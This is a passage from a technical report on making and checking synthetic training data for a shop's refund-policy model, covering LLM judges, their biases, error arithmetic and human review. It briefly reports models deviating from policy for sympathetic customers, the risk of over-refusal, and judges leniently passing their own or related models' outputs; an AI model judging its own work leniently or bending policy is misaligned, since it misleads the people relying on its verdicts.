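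A student model's test score can also rise because it learns to finish its answers within the length limit, which is useful but can be mistaken for better reasoning. In the maths and science experiment, training on the loop's problems raised the student's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for an older synthetic dataset. The student could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer, and it ran out of space in almost 24% of its answers before training on the loop's problems but only 4% afterwards. In one part of the test, about 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right had originally run out of space, so finishing within the limit accounts for about half of the improvement.

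### Testing obedience instead of skill

All of these tasks measure skill, so the strong solver succeeds where the weak solver cannot work out the answer. Following a refund policy depends less on skill. A small model can tell that 12 days is less than 30, and a large model that has never seen the shop's rules may be just as likely to refund opened software. Selecting examples by the gap between a small and a large model would mainly pick out requests with confusing dates or long messages, and would miss cases where the student can follow the policy but doesn't.

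A more suitable comparison is between the student with the policy in its prompt and the same student without it. Kulikov and colleagues point out that the two solvers can be the same model if the strong one has extra information, which here is the policy. The judge would score whether each reply reaches the outcome recorded in the plan. The researchers did not try this on a policy, but the shop could do so cheaply.

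Suppose the owner has confirmed that the shop refuses returns of working goods after 30 days, and the agent then sends each version of the student the same four requests five times.

| Request | Refunds without the policy | Refunds with the policy | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working photo editor, opened, day 12, with receipt | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Write many examples |
| The same program, still sealed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Keep some examples as the other half of the contrast pair |
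| Working kettle, day 40, from a customer with a sad story | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Improve the teacher's prompt before it writes any replies |
| Kettle that takes ten minutes to boil, day 40 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Ask the shop whether this counts as faulty |

The photo editor case has the kind of gap the agent is looking for. The sealed program case has no gap, so Autodata's rule would discard it. Discarding every such case would remove the permitted near-misses that guard against over-refusal. For a policy, the agent should therefore use the plan to decide which cases to keep and the gap to decide how many examples each one gets.

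The two kettle requests produce similar numbers for different reasons, which the agent can tell apart only by reading the replies. The policy is clear on one request, but the model departs from it when the customer's story is sympathetic. The slow kettle is inconsistent because the policy never defines "faulty", so the agent should not treat it as a hard question that needs a better solver. Rewriting that request until the model answers consistently would hide a gap that the policy's owner needs to know about.

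### Checking the outcome directly

In October 2026, the workplace software company ServiceNow introduced a system whose tasks are closer to policy-following. According to PyTorchKR's *AutoSynthData* (2026), the system starts from tasks that the student fails and a stronger teacher completes, then generates new tasks that need the same ability. Each task combines a user's request, the policies the agent must obey, and a verifier that determines whether the agent succeeded. The system runs every new task in a simulated company environment and keeps only those that pass its checks.

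The benchmark that ServiceNow used scores an agent by querying the company's database after the agent finishes. The shop could likewise check whether an order ends up marked as refunded. This would test the refund decision without a judge, although a judge would still have to assess the explanation given to the customer.

Fine-tuning on 2,000 synthetic examples raised the success rate of Gemma-4-26B, an open model, from 18.77% to 27.18% on IT service tasks and from 20.45% to 27.65% on tasks that span several departments' systems. ServiceNow used the same benchmark to find the model's weaknesses, choose the best saved version of the trained model and measure the improvement, so the gains may be smaller in an unfamiliar environment.

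A database check works only if someone knows the correct outcome. Autodata relies on the strong solver to help confirm that outcome, but the challenger and the solver could share a mistake. VADE (Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is more thorough. One agent builds the reference answer from quotations, and code checks the quotations against the sources. A second agent works out an answer from the same quotations without seeing the first agent's answer. A third compares the two answers and traces any difference to its cause. The system writes the question last, so that the evidence is enough to answer it.

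At least 76.7% of the finished finance tasks had needed a repair. The most common problem was a mismatch between the question and the scoring rules, such as when the rules required something the question had not asked for. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds then examined 186 tasks and found that 93.5% needed no substantial revision. Training on successful solutions to tasks from a set of 400 raised a 27-billion-parameter model's pass rate on 75 held-out tasks from 6.7% to 21.3%.

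Chen and colleagues also found that adding parts to a question did not make it harder. Models passed between 33% and 40% of tasks whether the scoring rules had five items or more than twenty. The models failed at judgments that changed the conclusion, such as which definition of a figure applied. For the refund data, a request that lists six products may be less useful than one where the customer mentions in passing that the box is open.

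This checking uses a lot of tokens. The median finance task used 24.4 million, most of them for the orchestrator's own judgments and checks. For the shop, a short script can independently work out the outcome of every settled cell from the five facts about the purchase, with almost no compute. A long constitution does not reduce to a few yes/no facts, so a second agent that derives each outcome without seeing the first answer may be worth the extra tokens there.

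## Automatic checks before people look

A teacher that writes 2,000 refund examples will get some of them wrong, and scripts and judges can remove many of the errors before anyone reads the data. Scripts usually run first because they cost almost nothing, while a judge costs money for every example. However, *ReThinker* (2026), which trains a model for scientific reasoning, applies format rules only after a strong judge has checked every answer.

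### Format, duplicates and test items

A format check confirms that the training software can read each record. A schema check confirms that every field is present and holds an allowed value, such as "compliant" or "non-compliant". Golebiowski and colleagues also discard examples that don't begin with a letter or number, and those shorter than the 5th percentile or longer than the 95th percentile of the customer's seed examples. These rules catch truncated replies and stray formatting marks, but they can't detect a wrong refund decision, and they remove some realistic messages. For example, "hi can i return this" may be shorter than all of the shop's seed examples, and "£40 for a kettle that leaks?" begins with a currency sign.

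A simple text comparison finds exact duplicates. For near-duplicates, Golebiowski and colleagues use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and expresses it as a share of their length. Each new example x gets the score

φ(x) = max ROUGE-L(x, aᵢ),

where the aᵢ are the seed examples and every example the system has already accepted. The system rejects x as a near-duplicate if the score is above 0.9 and as off-topic if it is below 0.1.

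For policy data, this check would break up many contrast pairs. Two 20-word messages that differ only in "sealed" and "opened" share 19 words in order and score 0.95, so the system would keep whichever came first and discard the other. The agent should therefore compare examples only within the same cell of the plan. Word overlap also misses paraphrases, such as "I've opened the box" and "the seal is already broken".

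The next check looks for test items that have slipped into the training data. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents chose training data for a model that reads images and text. They submitted each dataset to a program they could not alter, which checked the format and size, searched for exact matches and long overlapping passages with the test questions and answers, and returned any dataset that failed. A search like this misses paraphrased test items. It also can't stop information about the test from leaking through the scores, which the agents saw after every round and used to revise the data. The shop should keep a final set of test cases whose scores the agent never sees.

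### Consistency with the cited clause

If each record includes its cell number, clause and planned outcome, much of the next check needs little judgment. A model reads the finished message without seeing the plan and lists the five facts about the purchase. A script then works out the outcome from those facts and compares it with the planned one. This catches errors such as the teacher having the customer mention installing a program that was supposed to be sealed. A judge also has to check the reason given in the reply. For example, refusing to refund a working kettle on day 40 is correct, but the reply should not cite the software rule.

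Replies can also refer to text that the student will never see, such as "the policy above", and the student can learn to do the same. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), some of the teacher's explanations referred to the correct diagnosis it had been given. The student then used such phrases in 33.9% of its own answers, although it had been given no diagnosis. Filtering those phrases out of the training data almost eliminated them from the student's answers and significantly improved overall accuracy, but accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on one group of cases.

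None of these checks can find a mistake in the plan itself. If the agent recorded the wrong outcome for a cell, the script would reject the correct examples and keep the wrong ones.

### How much error a filter leaves

Let e be the share of bad examples before filtering, s the share of bad examples that the filter catches, and f the share of good examples that it wrongly rejects. The share of bad examples in the accepted data is then

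e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

The formula divides the bad examples that get through by all the examples that get through. If e is 10%, s is 80% and f is 5%, the result is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855), or about 2.3%. The table applies these rates to the shop's 2,000 examples and then adds a second filter with the same rates.

| | Bad examples left | Good examples left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
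| Before filtering | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| After one filter | 40 | 1,710 | 2.3% |
| After a second filter with independent errors | 8 | about 1,625 | 0.5% |
| After a second filter that shares most blind spots | 32 | about 1,625 | 1.9% |

The last row shows what happens if 30 of the 40 remaining errors come from a misreading that both judges share, such as treating the receipt rule as overriding the software rule. The second judge catches 8 of the other 10 errors and none of the 30, and it throws away about 85 more good examples. Even a 2% error rate can matter if the errors are all in the same direction, as they were in Baines and colleagues' experiment with the AI clerk.

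Real judges share a lot of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. If φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges provide as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ̄]

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

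Many items were open to interpretation, but that explains only part of the result. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On a benchmark of preferences between two replies, they were equivalent to 2.0, and the best single judge was right more often (95.5%) than the majority vote (92.7%). Choosing judges from different vendors, as Berlin and Swanda recommend, may not help much, because the judges in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different companies.

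Newer judges show a similar pattern. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared ordinary judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The typical decision model cost about a thirty-seventh as much, so a team could run one on every example and pass the close calls to a stronger judge. But irrelevant changes to a prompt tended to mislead both kinds of judge on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. A better second filter therefore works differently from the first, like the script that works out the outcome from the facts.

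### Measuring a judge against a gold set

To estimate s and f, the team runs the judge on a gold set and compares its verdicts with the experts' labels. The overall rate of agreement can be very misleading. If 10% of the gold set is bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the judge and the experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each side uses each label. For the judge that passes everything, both are 90%, so κ is 0.

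Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which contains experts' preferences between chatbot answers, a judge with 85% agreement had a κ of about 0.48. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure excludes. Rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. A published ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will apply refund rules.

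Asking the same judge several times does not solve the problem, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict each time. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly consistent verdicts, but they were also among the judges most biased towards an answer because of its position.

A gold set also needs enough bad examples. If 20 of its 200 items are bad and a judge catches 16, the estimated s is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The experts can add more bad examples, preferably real mistakes by the teacher, since invented ones may be easier to spot. They should also keep each expert's individual labels. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that pooling labels conceals how often people disagree, and it compares judges with individual raters at each level of consensus.

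Judges can do well on narrow questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, two people assessed 852 specific criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single judge agreed with a person 89.9% of the time. Asking a judge "Does the reply approve the refund?" is therefore probably safer than asking "Does the reply follow the policy?"

### Favouring related models

A teacher is often the most convenient judge of its own examples, but it may be too lenient. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can verify, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. Because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, this ratio probably compares two low error rates, but it was usually above 1 for the other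 judges too. The bias was much smaller on instruction-following tasks, and a majority vote of five model families reduced it but did not remove it. Criteria that describe a fault were more prone to the bias than criteria that describe a merit when judges assessed medical conversations. A shop could therefore ask whether a reply refuses the refund instead of whether it wrongly approves one.

A judge might also prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two explanations by having four families of open models judge every pairing of one another's answers, for 9,312 judgments. A family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than the same answers received from the other three. Judges could also predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this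 reduced the effect by 61%. However, *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost no bias of this kind in some older Claude models and the opposite bias in Llama 3 8B.

The same problem can recur when a judge scores the trained student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after a judge's bias towards students trained on output from the judge itself or a related model. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged the students against each other.

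The leakage score is how much a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. A student that wins 60% of contests under its own teacher and 40% under the other has a score of 20%. The score for a pair of teachers is the average of the two students' scores. With Mistral-7B as the student, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6%, while the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored about zero.

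For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. It was 8.9% for close relatives of the teachers and 2.8% for older generations of the same model families. Adding a model between teacher and student made less difference. The score was still 19–22% when the judge had trained a model that then wrote the student's data. Training on the teachers' preference labels instead of their replies gave 5.2%.

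The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair. The student evidently picks up a style that the judge favours, even though the judge does not recognise its source. Some of a teacher's traits can also survive strict filtering. Leakage may have inflated some of Autodata's gains. A judge from an unrelated model family is a better choice for the final score.

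### Length, order and tone

Judges used to have a reputation for preferring long answers, but recent results vary with the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) lengthened answers with filler and found that three judges preferred the longer versions, Claude preferred the shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, and all five of their 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, became more likely to reject it. A team can test its own judge by padding 50 good replies and counting how many verdicts change.

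The order of the two answers now affects verdicts less than it did. Swapping them changed at most 6 in 100 of the 2026 judges' verdicts, beyond those that changed on a simple repeat, compared with 37 and 21 for two older judges. Small open models still need care, since those that Awuni and colleagues tested as judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts after a swap. Emotional tone swayed the 2026 judges about as much as the older ones, although rewriting the answers to change their tone may also have made them less clear. This sensitivity to tone could affect verdicts on refund replies, which often include an apology.

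### Unstable readings of the policy

A judge's verdict can depend on how the policy is worded or arranged. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of AI agents at work and a safety policy, then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold. The researchers also repeated the original prompt, because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is identical, as GPT-5.4-mini did 6.8% of the time.

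The table gives the share of verdicts that changed beyond that baseline. A negative number means rewriting the policy caused fewer changes than repeating the prompt.

| Judge | All equivalent rewrites | Exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8% | −0.8% |

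The judges did respond to the policy's content. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32–71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. The strongest model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often under rewrites than under repetition, so better models may reduce the problem.

The shop's software rule is an exception to its receipt rule, so the agent could run its judge twice, once with each rule first, and set aside any example whose verdict changes. With long policies, judges can disagree about what the policy means. Zhang and colleagues used three judges to check replies against OpenAI's spec, and each pair of judges agreed on only 68–77% of the replies.

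### Outliers, suspect labels and balance

Some bad examples stand out only when a program compares them with the rest of the dataset. One useful measure is the loss, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to an example's reply. A high loss may mean that the example is wrong or that the student can learn from it. In the most successful setup Kang and colleagues tested, the agent kept examples with a high loss but used a second loss measure to remove likely noise. With a tenth as much data, its selection outperformed published methods.

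To find wrong labels, a team can split the data into five parts, train a small classifier on four and have it predict the labels in the fifth, then repeat for each part. Labels that differ from the classifier's confident predictions are worth checking. This works for scattered mistakes but not consistent ones. If the teacher wrongly approved the refund in every photo-editor case, the classifier would learn the same mistake and flag none of those cases.

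The balance check comes last because the earlier checks remove more examples from some cells than from others. The agent counts the examples left in each cell and writes more where too few remain. Refilling can make a judge's mistake much worse. If the judge wrongly rejects correct refusals in the photo-editor cell, the agent will keep writing replacements until the cell is full of incorrect examples that the judge accepts. An unusually high rejection rate should therefore stop the refilling until someone has read the rejected examples.

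### What filtering throws away

In the worked example, the first filter rejected 250 examples, of which 90 (36%) were good. Judges make more mistakes on difficult cases, so these losses could be concentrated in one difficult cell instead of spread evenly over the plan's 28 cells, at about three per cell. Since a cell has only 71 examples, the filter could remove nearly all the examples of the case the student most needs to learn.

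Several recent studies have measured how filtering affects the trained model. In *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents selected 10,000 examples by subject, simple rules, likely value to the student model and judged quality. Training on the selection beat training on the whole pool in 12 of 18 comparisons. In *SWE-Master* (2026), all the examples were correct solutions to programming problems, and removing problems that the teacher model always solved raised the student's success rate from 54.2% to 57.8%. That filter selected for difficulty, so the result does not measure the effect of removing errors.

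*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) tested two filters on mathematical proofs. Removing 121 examples with generation faults increased the number of high-scoring attempts from 25 to 41. Removing another 219, in which the teacher had needed the most hints and still made no progress, mainly helped the student finish its answers. Because the filters improved different things, a single quality score could hide each one's effect.

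Strict filtering can also make a student worse. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared a student trained on about 1,000 worked solutions with one trained on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The first scored 50.0% on AIME25, a mathematics competition, and the second scored 43.3%. That gap is two of the competition's 30 problems, but on a second competition the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. The filter had mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. It had also removed more than half the data, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

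Wrong solutions may help because much of their reasoning is sound. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) used two models to check 10,000 wrong attempts from each of its datasets, and most of the intermediate steps were correct. But training on additional correct attempts gave similar results, so the errors may add nothing. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), training on model-written solutions with wrong answers sometimes improved a student model more than training on correct solutions written by people, partly because the model-written style was closer to the student's.

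These results do not justify keeping replies with wrong refund decisions, because a short reply has no sound reasoning steps to make up for the wrong outcome. The agent should discard them, keep the customer's message and have the teacher write a new reply, so the difficult case stays in the dataset. It should also record which check rejected each example, so people sampling the accepted data can also read some of the rejected examples from every cell.

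## What data scientists check, and how much they must read

Automatic filters miss some errors, many of them because every judge makes the same mistake. People can find these errors, but slowly. At one minute each, reading all 2,000 refund examples would take about 33 hours, and datasets for general-purpose models are often far larger. The team therefore has to choose which examples to read and who should read them.

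### Where people step in

| Review point | What it mainly catches | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reading of the policy | Misread clauses, missing cases, unresolved conflicts | Policy owner |
| Pilot batch | Stock phrases, unrealistic customers, a rule the teacher misapplies | Data scientist and policy expert |
| Gold set | Judges that pass bad examples, reviewers who apply the policy differently | Policy experts to label, data scientist to choose the items |
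| Audit of the full set | Errors that every filter missed | Data scientist and policy expert |
| Disputed cases | Wrong labels, unclear clauses | Policy expert |
| Rejected examples | Good examples that the filters threw away | Data scientist and policy expert |
| Sign-off | Known faults that nobody fixed, a policy that has changed since the work began | Policy owner and data scientist |

The first review prevents the most work. Suppose the agent takes "within 30 days" to exclude day 30, but the shop means to include it. The owner can correct this by changing one line of the plan. Once the teacher has written the data, someone has to find and replace every example that falls on day 30. The automatic checks won't catch these examples, because the script that works out each outcome uses the same wrong cutoff.

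A pilot batch of 32 examples, one from each cell of the plan, shows how the teacher handles the whole policy before it writes the rest. (The shop has now decided about opened, faulty software, so all 32 cells have an outcome.) The first 32 examples the teacher writes in a full run would be a worse pilot because they might all come from two or three cells.

A data scientist can spot many faults without knowing much about refunds. Half the customers may open with the same phrase, or a reply may mention a document that the student model will never see. Other faults look fine to anyone who doesn't know the business. Suppose a reply offers store credit for a faulty toaster when the policy promises a refund. The reply is polite and seems generous, but the manager of the returns desk would notice the error at once. For a classifier that screens questions about dangerous chemicals, a chemist would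 fill the manager's role.

Both a data scientist and the returns manager need to read the rejected examples. The data scientist can see that a length rule has removed realistic short messages, while the returns manager has to decide whether a judge was right to reject a refusal. In the earlier worked example, 90 of the 250 rejected examples were good, so a random sample of 50 rejected examples would include about 18 good ones. If most of those 18 came from one cell or were rejected by one check, the team would know what to repair.

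### How many examples to read

Suppose a share p of a large dataset is wrong and reviewers read n examples at random. The chance that they meet no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of examples contain errors, a random sample of 300 has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of containing none. A team that finds no errors in 300 random examples can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For any reasonably large sample without errors, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size, so 100 examples give a limit of about 3%, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

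In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the 2% of examples that were contradictory undid the AI clerk's training. A sample of 300 would almost certainly include some of them, but it would have about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing a flaw that affects one example in a thousand. In a dataset of 100,000, that flaw would affect 100 examples, possibly all on the same subject.

When errors are concentrated in one part of the plan, which examples data scientists read matters as much as how many they read. The table covers the case where the 32 cells are equal in size and one contains errors.

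| Examples read | Chance of missing a cell that is all wrong | Chance of missing a cell that is half wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 32 at random | 36% | about 60% |
| 1 from each cell (32) | 0% | 50% |
| 300 at random | under 0.01% | under 1% |
| 10 from each cell (320) | 0% | under 0.1% |

The 36% is (31/32)³², the chance that 32 random draws all miss the bad cell. Reading one example from each cell takes the same time and always includes one from the bad cell. Reading ten from each cell would be a sensible audit for the shop. It takes a little over five hours, and if the reader finds no errors, the 1% limit for the whole dataset still holds.

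If a team reads the same number of examples from every cell, small cells count for too much in the overall error rate. To correct for this, the team multiplies each cell's error rate by that cell's share of the dataset and adds up the results. Sampling by cell requires more reading when the policy is long, since a policy with 500 clauses needs 500 examples to show each clause once. The team could then read more examples of the clauses where a mistake would do the most harm.

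If reviewers find 3 errors in 300 examples, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Correcting those three examples does little for the dataset, because the 1,700 unread examples probably contain about 17 more errors. The reviewers should look for a common cause, have the agent rewrite every affected example, and draw a new sample.

### When two reviewers disagree

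Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between a judge and the experts, works equally well for two people, as when a data scientist and the returns manager independently mark the same 50 replies.

| | Manager passes | Manager fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist passes | 40 | 3 |
| Data scientist fails | 3 | 4 |

The two reviewers agree on 44 of the 50 replies, or 88%. But each passes 86% of the replies, so they would often agree by luck. The chance that both pass a reply is 0.86 × 0.86 and the chance that both fail it is 0.14 × 0.14, which add up to about 0.76. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.5. At least one reviewer fails ten of the replies, and they agree on only four of those.

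If half the batch had been bad, with 22 replies that both raters passed, 22 that both failed and the same six disagreements, agreement would still be 88% but kappa would be 0.76. With only 50 replies, either figure is rough. The 95% interval for the kappa of 0.5 is about 0.1 to 0.9.

The two reviewers should calculate kappa before they discuss anything, then go through the six disagreements together. Some will be slips. Others may show that the data scientist has misunderstood a rule, or that the rule has two reasonable readings, in which case the owner should rewrite it. A high kappa shows that two people apply the policy in the same way, but both may be applying it incorrectly.

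### Giving experts the disputed cases

Experts use their time better when they read the cases most likely to be wrong. Google Research (2025) did this for classifiers that decide whether advertisements break a safety policy. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises the method. A prompted language model first labels a large pool of examples. Clustering then groups similar examples and finds places where the two labels overlap, which suggests that the model is unreliable near the boundary between them. Experts label only those examples. The team fine-tunes the model on the experts' labels, looks for new disagreements and repeats the process, using kappa to track how closely the model agrees with the experts.

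The comparison was between about 100,000 crowdworker labels and 250 to 450 expert labels collected over five or six rounds. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts 55–65% better, as measured by kappa, when trained on the expert labels instead of the crowdworker labels. This is a relative improvement, so the model could still have disagreed with the experts often. The number of labels fell 220- to 400-fold, much less than the 10,000-fold reduction in the title. The smaller set had both better labellers and better-chosen examples, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

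The experts also have to agree with one another. According to the technology site KOCPC, their labels beat the crowd's only when their kappa, a measure of agreement, was above 0.8. The shop should therefore decide what counts as faulty before paying anyone to label borderline kettles.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) presents a dataset of 12,726 product descriptions in four languages. Each description comes with a claim about the product, such as what colour it is, and a label recording whether the description supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The program that generated the descriptions also supplied the labels. Seven models, each with three prompts, then checked and voted on every label.

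The majority vote contradicted the original label in 1,416 cases, or 11.1%. An expert settled all of them and found that 946 of the original labels, about two-thirds, were wrong. A random sample of the same size would have contained about 135 wrong labels.

Scarinci and colleagues accepted the other 11,310 labels without review, but an expert audited 400 of them, including 100 on which all 21 votes agreed and 300 on which the votes were split. The expert overturned none of the unanimous labels and 12 (4%) of the split ones. Split votes made up 59.2% of the accepted labels, so their estimated error rate is 0.592 × 4%, or about 2.4% of all accepted labels. If the disputed cases are counted as fully corrected, the estimated error rate for the whole dataset is 2.1%, down from 9.5% before the expert's work.

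That 2.1% may be slightly too low. It assumes that the unanimous labels are all correct, but finding no errors in 100 examples only shows that their error rate is below about 3%, and at that rate the overall figure would be about 3.2%. It also assumes that the single expert who settled the disputes was always right. Still, the expert's work removed most of the errors, even though nobody looked at 86% of the dataset.

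If experts read only the examples that models dispute, they will miss errors that no model flagged. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes such errors in an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Nobody had specified the boundaries between some categories, so the labels were consistently wrong in the same direction. Automatic error detection could not find these mistakes, so the auditors had to read documents themselves. The shop's audit therefore has to include undisputed examples.

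### How people review a model's labels

The sampling arithmetic holds only if reviewers recognise an error when they see one. Two large experiments suggest that they often don't, especially when a model has already proposed an answer.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community discussions, mainly about health and vaccination. Some worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, either as text beside the quote or already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

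Without help, people chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. With GPT-4's suggestions on the screen, they chose 81–87%. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect. One label, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 uses to 19. People took 54 seconds per quote without help and 66 to 79 with the suggestions, although part of the difference came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. They felt more confident in their answers when they had the suggestions.

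This tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees is called anchoring, and it can badly distort a gold set. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against human labels using F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Suggestions also make reviewers look more consistent. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and on 38% when the screen highlighted those labels.

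The quotes had no single correct labelling, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them.

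People caught 82% of the errors in which the figure had a wrong digit and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong table cell. They caught only 31% of the errors in which the figure was in the right place but broke a written rule about what to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% accepted one correct suggestion that they could confirm only if they understood a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions.

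Most policy errors are the kind that people missed in the experiment. A reply that wrongly grants a refund for opened software can be fluent and free of typos, so a reviewer has to apply the refund rule to see the error. If reviewers caught only 31% of such errors, finding none in 300 examples would put the true error rate below about 3.2%, not 1%. The participants were not experts, and a returns manager would surely do better with refund rules, but the experiment is a good reason not to assign policy checks to whoever is available.

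Beck and colleagues also tested some common ways of managing reviewers. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. When people had to type in the correct value to reject a suggestion, they rejected fewer. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Attitudes mattered more than any of these. People sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors than people who liked them, and were more accurate overall.

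The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. In a model that accounted for other differences between participants, more time was associated with more errors caught and more false alarms. People spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, which may reflect practice, tiredness or both. The whole task took about ten minutes and Schroeder and colleagues' took about 35, so neither study shows how well people review after several hours of reading.

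### Keeping reviews independent

The best protection against anchoring is to collect the reviewer's answer before showing the model's. At the shop, the reviewer would see only the customer's message and the policy, and would choose to refund, refuse or ask a question. The screen would then show the teacher's reply and the planned outcome. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions saved no time.

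*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their writers, used this order for more than 10,000 items. Annotators judged each text first, and an expert then reviewed the cases where they and the models disagreed. The models were sometimes right, as when annotators missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. Because the models' answers came second, they helped catch such mistakes without influencing the first judgment.

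Blind relabelling can also test a finished review. Scarinci and colleagues had a second expert relabel all 400 audited items without seeing the first expert's answers or the models' votes. The two experts agreed on 395 items (kappa 0.98). Both were researchers on the project who knew the same product categories, so outsiders might agree less.

Planted errors measure how attentive reviewers are. The data scientist could hide 20 wrong replies among the 320 in the audit, mostly ones that break a rule, since those are the hardest to notice. If the manager finds 15 of them, the estimated catch rate is 75%, so finding six genuine errors would suggest that the sample contains about eight. Spreading the planted errors evenly also shows whether the manager misses more towards the end of the day, in which case shorter sessions might help. Someone must remove all 20 before training.

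The screen should also let reviewers reject a reply with one click and leave the rewriting to the agent or another person. A reviewer who has to write a replacement for every bad reply has a reason to approve it instead. Neither Beck and colleagues nor Schroeder and colleagues tested these remedies together, so it is unclear how much they would improve a finished dataset.

### Whether to keep people in the process

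There is a reasonable case for removing human reviewers. Human labels cost far more than a model's and are often less consistent. Scarinci and colleagues spent $290.50 on all 267,246 verdicts from their model judges, which would pay for less than five hours of an expert's time at $60 an hour. Human checks can also fail. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes labels for how the data in research papers was collected. People had already checked these labels, but when the researchers rechecked 100 of them with a model's help, 26% were still wrong. If reviewers approve most of what a model suggests, reviewing may add to the cost without improving the labels much.

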